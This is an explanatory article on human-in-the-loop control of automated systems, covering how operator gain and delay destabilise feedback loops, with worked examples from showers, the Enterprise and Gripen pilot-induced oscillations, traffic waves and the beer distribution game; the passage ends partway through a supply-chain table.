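# Human-in-the-loop control of automated systems: when operators improve performance and when they cause instability

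## What does it mean for a person to be in the control loop?

Human-in-the-loop control is an arrangement in which an automated system cannot begin or complete an action without a person's input. A pilot who steers an aircraft through its flight computers is in the loop, and so is a dispatcher who must confirm each switching operation on a power grid. In many other automated systems, a person has a looser role, such as watching the machine and stepping in if necessary, or responding when it signals for help. The operator is anyone who steers, approves, monitors or takes over. The aircraft or the grid is the controlled system, which engineers call the plant.

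Engineers and psychologists have long disagreed about how much automated systems gain from human operators. Some argue that people adapt to situations nobody planned for, and others that machines react faster and handle complex data more consistently. An operator can be both adaptable and slow, and so may rescue a system on one occasion and destabilize it on another. Which happens depends heavily on the feedback loop between the operator and the machine.

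### Feedback, gain and delay

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a controller measures the result of its last action and corrects the next one. A person adjusting a shower is the controller in such a loop. They feel the water temperature, turn the tap, and then feel the temperature of the water that arrives. The error is the difference between the temperature they want and the one they feel. The gain is how strongly they react to an error of a given size. At a gain of 1, they turn the tap by the amount that would remove the error, and at a gain of 0.5, by half that amount.

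Suppose a slow pipe now connects the tap to the shower head, so each change at the tap takes ten seconds to reach the bather. The water starts at 28 °C and the bather wants 38 °C. The bather feels the water and adjusts the tap every five seconds, with a gain of 1. The first adjustment is exactly right, but five seconds later the warmer water is still in the pipe, so the bather makes the same adjustment again. The water reaches 38 °C at ten seconds, and the second adjustment raises it to 48 °C at fifteen. The bather then turns the tap back twice for the same reason, and the shower keeps swinging between 28 and 48 °C for as long as the bather adjusts it this way.

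| Seconds | Gain 0.25 | Gain 0.5 | Gain 1 | Gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0 °C | 28.0 °C | 28.0 °C | 28.0 °C |
| 5 | 28.0 °C | 28.0 °C | 28.0 °C | 28.0 °C |
| 10 | 30.5 °C | 33.0 °C | 38.0 °C | 40.0 °C |
| 15 | 33.0 °C | 38.0 °C | 48.0 °C | 52.0 °C |
| 20 | 34.9 °C | 40.5 °C | 48.0 °C | 49.6 °C |
| 25 | 36.1 °C | 40.5 °C | 38.0 °C | 32.8 °C |
| 30 | 36.9 °C | 39.3 °C | 28.0 °C | 18.9 °C |

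At a gain of 1.2, each swing is wider than the one before. The system is unstable, meaning that corrections make deviations grow instead of shrink. This happens because the bather makes strong corrections based on old information. If the bather waited ten seconds between adjustments, a strong correction would work, and a gain of 1 would remove the whole error in one step.

The important quantity is the effective delay, the total time between an error appearing and a correction taking effect. Both the equipment and the person add to it. Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, cited an experiment in which pilots were blindfolded and disoriented, then had to level the aircraft once they could see again. On average, they took 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when they saw only their instruments and 1.35 seconds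 when they saw the ground, much longer than an autopilot would have taken.

Prediction can make up for some of the delay. A bather who knows how long the water takes to arrive can wait for it before adjusting the tap again, and a display can give an operator similar help. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank simulated steering a small submarine by slow-scan video, in which new pictures arrive only at intervals. Manual control was practically impossible with the video alone, but it was good when Verplank laid a forecast of the vehicle's movement over the picture.

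### Performance and stability

Performance is a matter of how small the errors are, and stability of whether they die out. Engineers usually score performance by adding up errors over time. Rieger (2014), in *Resilient Control Systems Practical Metrics Basis for Defining Mission Impact*, describes two common scores, where ε(t) is the error at time t:

- the integral of the squared error, ∫ ε(t)² dt, which weighs large errors heavily;
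- the integral of time multiplied by the absolute error, ∫ t|ε(t)| dt, which weighs errors more heavily the longer they last.

The same change can improve performance and bring instability closer. One measure of performance in the shower is the sum of the squared errors at every five-second check until the water settles. A lower total is better. The cautious bather, with a gain of 0.25, totals about 296. The bolder one, with a gain of 0.5, totals 240, even though the water overshoots by 2.5 degrees. But doubling the bolder bather's gain would produce the endless swing, while the cautious bather's gain would have to quadruple to do so.

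The difference shows when conditions change. If the water takes twenty seconds to arrive instead of ten, the highest gain that still lets the errors die out falls from 1 to about 0.45. The bolder bather's shower now swings ever wider, and the cautious bather's still settles. An operator's good record therefore says little about how close the loop was to instability while they earned it. (Pilots and aircraft obey the same logic, with more demanding mathematics.)

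### The operator's roles

A person can have different roles in a feedback loop, and the role determines how their delay affects the system. An operator who steers continuously adds their reaction time to every correction. An operator who approves each action leaves the calculation to the machine, but the machine can't act until they approve. Both operators are in the loop, and if either does nothing, a necessary control action isn't carried out.

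An operator who watches the system and can intervene is "on the loop". The system acts by itself unless the operator intervenes. The operator's delay is usually harmless, but it may matter a great deal when something goes wrong, because the operator must then notice the fault, understand it and act.

In other systems, a person's only role is to give advice when the system requests it. In remote assistance, for example, a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle at its request. The vehicle does its own steering and braking, so a slow answer delays it without making its control unstable, provided it can wait safely where it is.

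The operator may also be absent, but people must still maintain and calibrate the equipment. Fitts and colleagues pointed out that mistakes in this work can have much the same consequences as an operator's.

The best-known scale of such roles comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled vehicles and mechanical arms for underwater search, recovery and handling. Its ten levels range from the person doing everything unaided to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. At some levels in between, the computer waits for approval or acts unless the person vetoes the action in time.

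In supervisory control, the operator gives instructions and a computer runs the fast feedback loop on site. SUPERMAN, an experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked this way. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut, recorded the position and entered a short series of commands. The arm then gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm repeated the cycle. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling the control stick.

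So one person programmed, watched and sometimes steered during a single job. When the quick corrections happen at the arm, a slow link to the surface delays the next instruction but does not make the arm oscillate.

A single scale of automation poorly describes a machine that does nearly all of one part of a task and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An air traffic system might collect and analyse radar data with almost no human help but leave the controller to choose and issue every instruction.

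### What people and machines each do better

Scales of this kind describe the possible divisions of work but don't show which is best. The classic attempt to identify the best division is a list that Fitts and colleagues, a group of ten psychologists, drew up in 1951 for the American authorities planning the future of air traffic control.

| People surpassed the machines of 1951 in | The machines of 1951 surpassed people in |
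|---|---|
| detecting very faint light or sound | reacting fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| recognising patterns | repetitive, routine work |
| improvising and changing procedure | holding information briefly, then erasing it all |
| storing a great deal for years and recalling what matters | deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| inductive reasoning, from cases to principles | doing many things at once |
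| judgement | |

The group based some of this on measurement and some, as it admitted, on informed opinion. For example, automatic telephone exchanges had collapsed completely under the load of calls after disasters, and in the group's opinion human switchboard operators would probably have put at least some calls through. The group did not take this as proof that people cope better with overload in general.

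They warned that people who mostly watch machines lose attention and practice, so they proposed that machines monitor people instead. For instance, equipment could make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of airspace.

People have lost some of the advantages over machines that the Fitts list gave them. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defended the list but granted that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers, and that computers already beat people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognising faces. People's advantages have only diminished since then. Fitts and colleagues had allowed for such changes, as they compared people with "present-day machines" and wrote that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build.

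Updating the list would not answer the main objection to it, that people's abilities change. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that the list rests on a "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses" (quoted in de Winter and Dodou). When a machine takes over part of a job, the person who does the rest gets different practice and works with different information. Parasuraman and colleagues started from the same observation, that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A designer who matches tasks to abilities is therefore using measurements that will be out of date once the machine is installed.

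The 1951 report gives an example from air traffic control. Many centres had new boards for tracking flights, and in most of them the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. Assistants therefore learned little on the job, and Fitts and colleagues thought the authorities might soon have to open special schools for controllers. Moving a board was enough to change what assistants would be able to do later, even though no machine had taken over any of their work. The group saw the same danger in automatic pilots, which might weaken human pilots' skill in manual flying.

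Fitts later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou think that too harsh. They argue that the list captures the main regularity of automation, that people automate a task once a machine does it better, and that the critics' alternatives give no explicit answer about whether to automate a given task. They have a point about the alternatives. But they defend the list as a theory that explains designers' past decisions, not as a guide to new ones. Their defence doesn't answer Dekker and Woods's objection, which concerns what happens to the operator after designers decide what to automate.

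### The operator as a source of disturbance

Newer work on resilient control systems combines both sides of the dispute in one description. It began with power stations, chemical works and other infrastructure, where faults and attacks can take forms that designers did not anticipate. Rieger, Gertman and McQueen (2009), in *Resilient Control Systems*, define such a system as one that maintains awareness of its own state and an accepted level of normal operation through disturbances, including unexpected and malicious ones.

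In their account, people help because they use rules of thumb and analogies to understand new situations quickly. People also threaten resilience, because nobody can reliably predict what they will do when they are tired, under stress or very uncertain. More information does not always help. Gertman (2009), in *Human factors and data fusion as part of control systems resilience*, warns that the amount of data in an advanced control system can make it hard for operators to take it in and respond properly.

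Rieger measures the harm by how late the operator's response is and how far it departs from the desired response. These measures closely resemble the quantities in the shower example. In Rieger's model of a simple industrial process, a late response adds delay, while faulty values change the gain and how fast the process responds. The performance scores are then the same whether the cause was a bad sensor, a slow network or a late human decision.

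How much delay a system can tolerate depends on what surrounds the control loop. In Rieger's example, a tank feeds a distillation column in a chemical plant. The tank evens out variations in flow, so a slow decision may do no harm at first. If the disturbance continues until the tank can no longer absorb it, the process may become unstable, and the plant then has to shut down and restart.

Measuring operators by their departure from the desired response suits their failures better than their successes, because it requires somebody to know what the desired response is. The plant's engineers can specify it beforehand for a familiar upset, but nobody has specified it for the novel situations where people are supposed to be most useful. In those situations, an operator who improvises well may at first seem to be making a mistake.

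## How can a skilled operator make a stable machine oscillate?

A skilled operator can make a stable machine oscillate by making corrections that are too strong given the delay in the loop, as the bather did in the shower. Most of the evidence comes from aviation. Pilots are harder to describe than the bather because they change how they steer to suit the aircraft, so engineers model the pilot and the aircraft together.

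### The crossover model

*Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) introduces its model with recordings of a professional flying instructor. The instructor watched an unpredictably varying error on a screen and tried to keep it at zero by moving a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger. The stick controlled a different simulated system in each recording.

| What the stick set | A similar task | What the person responded to | Effective delay |
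|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of movement | a car's heading at moderate speed | the error | 0.14 s |
| Speed of movement, after a lag | the roll of a conventional aircraft | the error and its rate of change | 0.16 s |
| Acceleration | the attitude of a spacecraft without damping | the error's rate of change | 0.43 s |
| Speed of movement, in a system that diverges by itself | the heading of an oversteering car above its critical speed | the error | 0.07 s |
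| Position | aircraft attitude, when a computer holds the attitude the pilot sets | the accumulated error | 0.18 s |

(The last row comes from a less practised volunteer who was not a pilot. All the delays are approximate, as McRuer and Krendel found them by sliding one trace along another until the two matched.)

The person behaved very differently across these systems, but the person and the system together behaved in nearly the same way each time. For example, when the stick set the acceleration, the instructor anticipated by responding to how fast the error was changing. This made up for the system's sluggishness but tripled the delay.

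The crossover model describes what the combinations had in common. The output moves towards its target at a speed proportional to the error a moment ago:

speed of output at time t = ωc × error at time (t − τ)

Here τ is the effective delay, and ωc measures how strongly the operator and the controlled system together correct an error. If ωc is 3 per second and the error is one degree, the output moves at three degrees per second. Doubling the operator's gain doubles ωc.

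For an error that oscillates at a frequency ω, engineers write the same relation as ωc·e^(−jωτ)/(jω), where j is the square root of −1. The size of this expression is ωc/ω, so the correction is weaker for faster errors. The size is 1 when ω equals ωc, so ωc is called the crossover frequency. It is measured in radians per second. A full cycle is 2π radians, so 3 radians per second is about one cycle every two seconds.

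The model leaves out the small random movements that people add, and it is reliable only near the crossover frequency, but that region matters most. *Objective evaluation of human manual control adaptation boundaries using a cybernetic approach* (Lu, 2018) simulated how people would control 505 variants of an aircraft based on a small business jet, and checked the approach in experiments. Performance and steering were most sensitive to changes in the aircraft's response near 3 radians per second, in the crossover region. Participants were poor at judging whether the aircraft had changed, and Lu stopped using their ratings. An operator may therefore adapt to a change, or fail to, without being able to report it.

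### How much delay the loop can bear

At the crossover frequency, a swing is the same size after one pass around the control loop, so stability depends on timing. A correction that lags by half a cycle, or 180 degrees, pushes in the same direction as the swing it should oppose, and the swing then sustains itself.

Two things use up those 180 degrees. An output whose speed depends on the error peaks a quarter of a cycle after the error does, which takes 90 degrees. The delay takes another ωc·τ radians, or 57.3 times that number in degrees. The phase margin is what remains:

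phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ωc·τ

It reaches zero when ωc·τ equals π/2, or about 1.57. Below that value errors die out, and above it they grow.

Suppose a pilot and an aircraft have a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second and an effective delay of 0.3 seconds. Their product is 0.9, so the phase margin is about 38 degrees. Adding a computer and filters that delay the response by another 0.25 seconds raises the product to 1.65 and lowers the margin to about minus 5 degrees. If the pilot keeps steering the same way, the aircraft swings once every 2.2 seconds, and each swing is about 15% larger than the last.

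These numbers are realistic. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as typical for the human part of the delay. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (Tohidi and Yildiz, 2020) fits curves to earlier experiments on the crossover frequency. For slowly changing targets, the curves give about 4.8 radians per second when the stick sets position, 4.3 when it sets speed and 3 when it sets acceleration.

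When the stick sets acceleration, even a good pilot has little phase margin. With the instructor's delay of 0.43 seconds, a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second would leave only 16 degrees. The recordings of that task contained an almost regular oscillation that was absent from the signal the instructor was following. McRuer and Krendel attributed such oscillations to high gain and a low phase margin.

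Pilots have a good reason to work near the limit, because a higher gain makes errors smaller. McRuer and Krendel give a simple rule for disturbances that are slow compared with the crossover frequency:

mean squared error ≈ ⅓ × (ωi/ωc)² × mean squared disturbance

where ωi is the highest frequency in the disturbance. Doubling the crossover frequency halves the typical error. A pilot who must touch down at a precise spot therefore has every incentive to steer more forcefully than one who is merely cruising.

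### Machines that only a fast controller can hold

A loop can also fail because its corrections are too weak. Some controlled systems diverge unless something keeps correcting them, as a broom does when a person balances it on a hand. In the simplest case, an error x grows at a rate λ, and the operator corrects in proportion to the error they saw τ seconds ago, with a gain k:

rate of change of x = λ·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

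The gain k must be higher than the error's growth rate λ, or the error will grow faster than the operator corrects it. The gain must also stay below an upper limit, at which the delay τ makes the error oscillate steadily at some frequency ω. This oscillation requires k·cos(ωτ) = λ and k·sin(ωτ) = ω. Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/λ. Because the tangent of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees is larger than the angle in radians, ω/λ must be larger than ωτ, which is possible only if λ·τ is less than 1.

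Suppose an error would double every 0.35 seconds if nobody acted, which is a growth rate of 2 per second. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, any gain between 2 and about 4 keeps the system stable. With 0.4 seconds, the upper limit falls to about 2.8, and with 0.5 seconds, no gain works. An operator who also responds to the error's rate of change can stabilize the system somewhat beyond this limit, but no human can stabilize a system that diverges fast enough.

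The instructor in McRuer and Krendel's recordings stabilized a system with a growth rate of 2, with a delay of only 0.07 seconds. Some modern fighters, however, are too unstable for a pilot to control without computers. Saab's JAS 39 Gripen is aerodynamically unstable by design. According to *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993) from Statens haverikommission, Sweden's accident investigators, a person's senses and reactions are not good enough to notice and correct the disturbances. Computers must correct them in an automatic inner loop, so that the pilot steers what feels like a stable aircraft.

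The case for automating the inner loop is overwhelming. But the pilot steers with the same control surfaces that the computers use to keep the aircraft stable, and in the Gripen the pilot's commands conflicted with the computers' commands.

### Delay that grows with effort

A pilot-induced oscillation is one that arises between a pilot and an aircraft. Statens haverikommission describes it as a mismatch between the pilot's steering and the aircraft's response, although the name suggests that the pilot is to blame. The pilot becomes another mechanical element in the control loop and can't stop the oscillation by willpower. This kind of oscillation requires a responsive aircraft and a task that demands precision, and usually something that surprises the pilot.

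Fly-by-wire aircraft have introduced new causes of such oscillations. In these aircraft, computers and electrical signals replace the mechanical linkage between the stick and the control surfaces, the hinged panels that turn the aircraft. National Academies' *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) notes that this typically delays the surfaces' response to the pilot's command by tenths of a second. The pilot also cannot feel through the stick that a surface is already moving as fast as it can.

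A control surface adds delay when it reaches its maximum speed. Suppose the pilot's commands call for a surface to swing 15 degrees either way at 3 radians per second. To follow them, the surface would have to reach 45 degrees per second. If it can reach only 20, it falls behind. When the command reverses, the surface keeps moving in its original direction until the command passes it on the way back. In a steady swing, the surface then lags by about 46 degrees of phase, which is equivalent to 0.27 seconds of extra delay, slightly more than the delay that destabilized the loop in the earlier calculation.

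Gentle commands don't cause this lag, so a pilot can fly for hours with a comfortable margin and lose all of it in one hard correction. The lag makes the error larger, the pilot responds with a larger command, and the control surface falls further behind. This is why the National Academies describe the onset of some of these oscillations as "cliff-like".

### The Enterprise landing

NASA's first space shuttle, Enterprise, flew only in landing tests. A modified Boeing 747 carried it up and released it to glide to Edwards Air Force Base in California. Smith (1981) reconstructed the last of these five glides, flown in 1977, in *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation Experienced on the Approach and Landing*.

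The first four landings, on a dry lakebed, went smoothly. Pilots rated the pitch control about 2 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best. On the fifth flight, the pilot attempted a precision landing on a runway. Close to the ground, the pilot moved the stick to raise and lower the nose and so control the rate of descent. The movements grew to more than 20 degrees from one extreme to the other, about once every two seconds. The elevons, the wing surfaces that control both pitch and roll, reached the software's limit of 20 degrees per second.

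The shuttle's nose kept swinging up and down, and the swings neither grew nor died out. Then the main wheels touched the runway and the shuttle rolled to the right. The software gave pitch commands priority when the elevons were moving at their maximum speed, so the pilot had little roll control left, and a second, side-to-side oscillation began. The two oscillations together lasted more than 12 seconds.

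The control system may have added up to 0.38 seconds of delay. At one full oscillation every two seconds, that is 68 degrees of lag, not counting the pilot's own delay. Smith calculated that the saturated elevons added about 50 degrees to the lag in the shuttle's pitch rate. The stick made the problem worse because it became more sensitive the further the pilot moved it.

Delay appears to have been essential to the oscillation. In simulator trials after the flight, oscillations occurred when the added delay was close to the Enterprise's, and a shorter delay eliminated them. In Smith's analysis, a delay of only 0.1 seconds at least halved the pilot gain needed to start an oscillation.

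Analysts had warned that the shuttle was prone to such oscillations. None of the four good landings had required the pilot to hit a particular spot on a runway, so those landings and the pilots' good ratings were no evidence against the warning.

### The Gripen crashes

The Gripen crashed twice during its development. The first prototype was destroyed while landing at Linköping on 2 February 1989, after a pilot-induced oscillation (Aviation Safety Network, 2010). The test pilot survived, and he was also flying the first production aircraft when it crashed during a display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. Statens haverikommission concluded that shortcomings in the control system caused both accidents.

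The pilot was certainly skilled, with 4,364 hours of military flying and about 50 displays in the Gripen. The investigators reconstructed the second crash from the flight recorders:

1. The pilot flew a slow, steep left turn at under 300 metres. The nose was at an average of 21.7 degrees to the oncoming air, above the display's limit of 20 degrees. Above that angle an automatic trim function switched off, so the pilot had to hold the stick slightly to the right.
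2. To level the wings, the pilot moved the stick right and forward by about as much as in practice. Because the movement started to the right of centre, the stick briefly reached its stop. The aircraft's roll accelerated about 25% faster than in practice.
3. A software function that kept the surfaces from reaching the end of their travel changed the aircraft's response. The nose briefly failed to drop, so the pilot pushed the stick further forward, while also moving it left to stop the roll.
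4. The surfaces reached their maximum speed. The delay between stick and aircraft grew, and the aircraft began to oscillate in both roll and pitch.
5. The aircraft rolled too far to the right and its nose dropped. The pilot pulled the stick back hard. Because of the delay, the stabilizing system was pushing the nose up at the same moment, and the two commands added together.
6. The nose rose faster than the surfaces could counter, even after the pilot pushed the stick fully forward. The aircraft stalled, too low to recover.

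The aircraft went out of control about 2.5 seconds after the turn ended. The pilot ejected unhurt, and the aircraft fell on the island of Långholmen, in the middle of the city. About 15 people reported injuries, most of them minor.

The Enterprise's swings stayed the same size, while the Gripen's grew until it stalled, probably because the Gripen, an unstable aircraft, also needed its control surfaces to stay in the air. When surfaces fall behind, they also move less far than the pilot commands, which lowers the gain and can keep a stable aircraft's oscillation from growing. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), two Saab engineers, wrote that the control system of a fighter like the Gripen typically provides a phase margin of 45 degrees. The 46-degree lag calculated above would use up all of it.

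The pilot had flown below the minimum height and above the permitted angle, but later simulations showed that a similar manoeuvre could stall the aircraft at angles well below 20 degrees, and every Gripen had the same flaw. Saab's engineers had known that the aircraft could stall in this way. They judged the margin sufficient because they assumed that no pilot would steer in a way that would cause it, and they left it out of the pilots' manual. The investigators found that judgement reasonable, but thought that existing knowledge about saturated surfaces should have prompted a deeper analysis.

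The assumption about pilots rested partly on simulators, and the report contains evidence that pilots steer more gently in them. Three test pilots made comparable landings in the air and in Saab's simulator. On Saab's measure of stick activity, they scored 14, 24 and 11 in the air and 10, 7 and 2 in the simulator. The simulator didn't move, its view was simple, and nobody's life was at stake. A test with relaxed pilots will overestimate the phase margin, because the margin depends partly on the operator's gain.

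### When the controller adapts too

The crossover model assumes that people adapt to a machine that stays the same. An adaptive controller, however, changes its own gains during operation, for example to compensate for damage or an error in the designers' model of the aircraft. It could do some of the adapting that makes human pilots valuable. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (Habboush and Yildiz, 2022) notes that such controllers are still uncommon in piloted aircraft and that they interacted badly with pilots in several flight tests.

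A pilot and a controller can make a loop unstable when both correct for the same damage. Suppose the loop has a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second and a delay of 0.3 seconds, and damage halves the effect of the control surfaces. The crossover frequency falls to 1.5. Doubling the gain of either the pilot or the controller alone would restore it to 3. If both gains double, it rises to 6 and the phase margin falls to about minus 13 degrees, which makes the loop unstable.

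Tohidi and Yildiz at Bilkent University studied when a pilot and aircraft remain stable together. In their model, the aircraft's properties are fixed but unknown to the pilot, who keeps adjusting until the combined system follows the crossover model. They proved that the system's deviation from the crossover model shrinks to zero as long as the pilot's delay is below some limit. They also evaluated their model against data from people using a joystick and a monitor.

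Habboush and Yildiz put an adaptive controller inside that loop. Pilots must predict what the aircraft will do a moment later to make up for their own delay, but the controller changes the aircraft's behaviour while they predict it. Habboush and Yildiz could prove only that the errors stay within bounds, again if the delay is short enough. This guarantee is weaker than the one for an aircraft whose behaviour is fixed, perhaps partly because they also included limits on how far the pilot can move the stick. They also assume that pilots know the length of their own delay and the normal behaviour of the aircraft, though real pilots in an emergency may know neither very well.

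The design of the adaptive controller also matters. In *Modeling, Control and Human-In-The-Loop Stability Analysis of an Elastic Quadrotor*, Eraslan and Yildiz (2020) derived a stability condition for a remote operator, an adaptive controller and a four-rotor drone with flexible arms. The condition depends on the operator's delay. They also compared two controllers in simulation. The conventional one adjusts itself until the drone behaves like a fixed mathematical model of ideal behaviour. The other, which Yucelen and colleagues helped to develop, moves the model towards the drone's actual behaviour while the two differ, so the adjustments are less abrupt. The arms vibrated less with this second controller, but it temporarily holds the drone to a looser standard.

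### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is for the operator to correct less strongly. In the example with 0.55 seconds of delay, the pilot could restore the original margin of 38 degrees by reducing the crossover frequency from 3 to about 1.6 radians per second. The typical error would then nearly double, according to McRuer and Krendel's rule. That may be acceptable in cruise, but pilots most want small errors during a precision landing. They would also have to lower their gain just when a growing error seems to require a stronger response.

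Pilots can also let go of the stick. Statens haverikommission considers this the only thing a pilot can do once the oscillation has begun. Letting go takes the pilot out of the loop, which stops the oscillation if the aircraft and its automatic systems are stable on their own. But then nobody is steering, which may be fatal close to the ground. The pilot also has to recognize the oscillation in time. The Gripen had a light to warn that its control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed, but Saab had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, and the light came on after the aircraft was out of control.

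Engineers can instead reduce the pilot's gain in software. After the Enterprise landing, NASA added a suppression filter to the signal from the stick. Such filters weaken rapid back-and-forth movements before they can drive the control surfaces to their maximum speed, but a pilot who needs a fast, large movement also gets less of it. Ordinary smoothing filters also add lag. One with a time constant of 0.1 seconds reduces the phase margin by about 17 degrees at 3 radians per second, nearly half of the 38 degrees in the example.

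Saab's solution for the Gripen was more selective. FlightGlobal reported that the new software had 11 filters, which limited the pilot's commands only when the surfaces approached their maximum speed. It also removed the delay when the pilot quickly changed a command. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson describe a way to compensate for the lag of a surface that has reached its maximum speed. In general, such methods make the surface reverse as soon as the command does. This improves timing but reduces accuracy, because the surface doesn't reach the position the pilot asked for.

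Evidence from other flight tests is mixed. *Flight Evaluation of an Aircraft with Side- and Center-Stick Controllers* describes an algorithm designed to counter oscillations when an aircraft's control surfaces are saturated. In one study, it greatly improved the aircraft's performance when it worked properly, but in another it helped less at first. The researchers suspected that the cockpit sticks might explain the difference, so they flew a third study to test this. Such an algorithm may need adjusting for a different stick, because a stick's design affects how quickly and how far the pilot moves it.

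All these filters take some control away from the pilot. According to Statens haverikommission, making it impossible to exceed the aircraft's limits always reduces performance. Control surfaces that move faster would leave the pilot's authority intact, but the investigators noted that fitting them would require extensive changes to the aircraft.

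## Can sensible actions by operators destabilise a larger network?

Operators can destabilise a network even when each controls their own part well. Pilots in an oscillation are reacting to an aircraft, but drivers, shopkeepers and grid engineers also react to each other. Each person's correction therefore disturbs the next person, and this new disturbance may be larger than the one that prompted the correction.

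### Traffic jams without an obstacle

In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan published an experiment with 22 cars on a circular, single-lane track 230 metres long, with no junction or bottleneck to cause a jam. The drivers set off at a steady 30 km/h and traffic flowed smoothly at first, but eventually, according to Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, a wave began to travel backwards around the circle. Some cars almost stopped, and others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front.

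The wave grew from tiny differences in speed. When a car slows slightly, the driver behind notices a moment later and has to brake harder to make up for the delay. The next driver then reacts to this harder braking, again after a delay.

A version of the crossover model shows when this happens. Suppose each driver tries to match the speed of the car ahead, with a gain k and an effective delay τ:

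rate of change of own speed = k × (speed of car ahead − own speed), both as they were τ seconds ago

Each driver's own loop is stable as long as k·τ is below 1.57, the limit for a pilot and an aircraft. But the limit for a line of cars is lower. If the speed of the car ahead swings at a frequency ω, the follower's speed swings too, and its swing is larger or smaller by a factor of

k / √(k² + ω² − 2kω·sin ωτ)

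This factor exceeds 1 when ω is less than 2k·sin(ωτ). For slow swings, sin(ωτ) is close to ωτ, so some swings will grow from car to car whenever k·τ exceeds 0.5. Engineers call such a line of cars "string unstable". Drivers with a k·τ between 0.5 and 1.57 follow the car ahead without losing control, but they amplify some of its swings.

In the table, the delay is one second, and the first car's speed swings by 1 km/h about once every nine seconds.

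| Gain (per second) | Phase margin of each driver | Swing after 5 cars | Swing after 10 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67° | 0.2 km/h | 0.04 km/h |
| 0.6 | 56° | 1.5 km/h | 2.2 km/h |
| 0.8 | 44° | 3.3 km/h | 10.6 km/h |

Even the drivers in the last row have about the phase margin typical of a fighter aircraft's control system, and an examiner riding with them would find nothing wrong with their driving.

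Gentler drivers keep the line stable, but they need more room. If the car ahead slows for good by 18 km/h, the gap shrinks by 12.5 metres at a gain of 0.4 and by about 6 metres at a gain of 0.8. The cars on the Japanese track had only about 10 metres each, including the length of the car. (Real drivers also respond to the size of the gap, which this model leaves out.)

### Do automated cars do better?

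One automated car can stop the wave. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the ring experiment with a car whose speed a computer could control. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a review, describes one run with just over 20 cars. With people driving, a wave formed, and after about 90 seconds every car was speeding up and braking periodically. A computer then took over one car's speed while a person kept steering, and the wave soon disappeared. In the experiments, this control also improved fuel economy and reduced hard braking.

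An automated car can smooth out a stop-and-go wave more easily on a ring road, because nobody can overtake it or cut in ahead of it and the wave has to pass through it on every lap. The CIRCLES project therefore took 100 automated vehicles to Interstate 24 near Nashville in 2022, where a monitoring system could track every vehicle. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single automated vehicle in one of the four lanes reduced both the oscillations in speed and the speed differences between vehicles. This is good evidence that the method works outside a closed track, but it concerns one vehicle's effect on the traffic around it, not the effect of 100 vehicles on a whole motorway.

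The automation that people can buy has performed less well. Adaptive cruise control automatically brakes and accelerates to keep a set distance from the car ahead. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) tested a 2015 luxury electric car with such a system. They recorded its speed and its gap to the car ahead, then fitted separate car-following models to its behaviour at the shortest and longest following distances. Both models were string unstable, so a long enough line of these cars could turn some small disturbances into jams, as human drivers do.

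The models still damped some disturbances in lines of moderate length. Similarly, at a gain of 0.8, the simple model above amplifies swings that take longer than about four seconds and damps faster ones. A driver testing such a car might therefore never notice the problem, especially with only one car ahead.

The automated car on the ring damped waves, while the commercial car amplified some of them. The effect depends on the rule the controller uses to brake in response to changes ahead, and on the information available to it. Automating a poor rule does not improve it. According to *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), experiments with cars that exchange data had achieved string stability, even with human drivers among them, but the cars then on sale could not do this. A car that receives data from further ahead can start braking before the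 car in front does, which makes up for some of its delay.

### Ordering beer that is already on its way

People in supply chains have plenty of time to think, because delays last weeks, but they still create swings. The standard demonstration is the beer distribution game, which grew out of Jay Forrester's work on industrial dynamics. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) describes a game in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each fills the orders of the player below and orders more beer from the player above, and in the usual version only the retailer sees what customers buy.

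In John Sterman's 1989 controlled experiment with the game, a small change in customer demand led to large swings in orders towards the factory. According to *MANGO Arena* (2026), Sterman's explanation was that players give too little weight to the supply line, meaning the beer they have ordered but not yet received.

Suppose a player has 12 kegs in stock, sells 4 a week and receives each order three weeks after placing it. Demand then rises to 8 kegs a week and stays there. Every week, the player orders what they just sold plus any shortfall from a target stock of 12. The table compares a player who ignores outstanding orders with one who takes them into account.

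| Week | Order, ignoring outstanding orders | Stock | Order, counting outstanding orders | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
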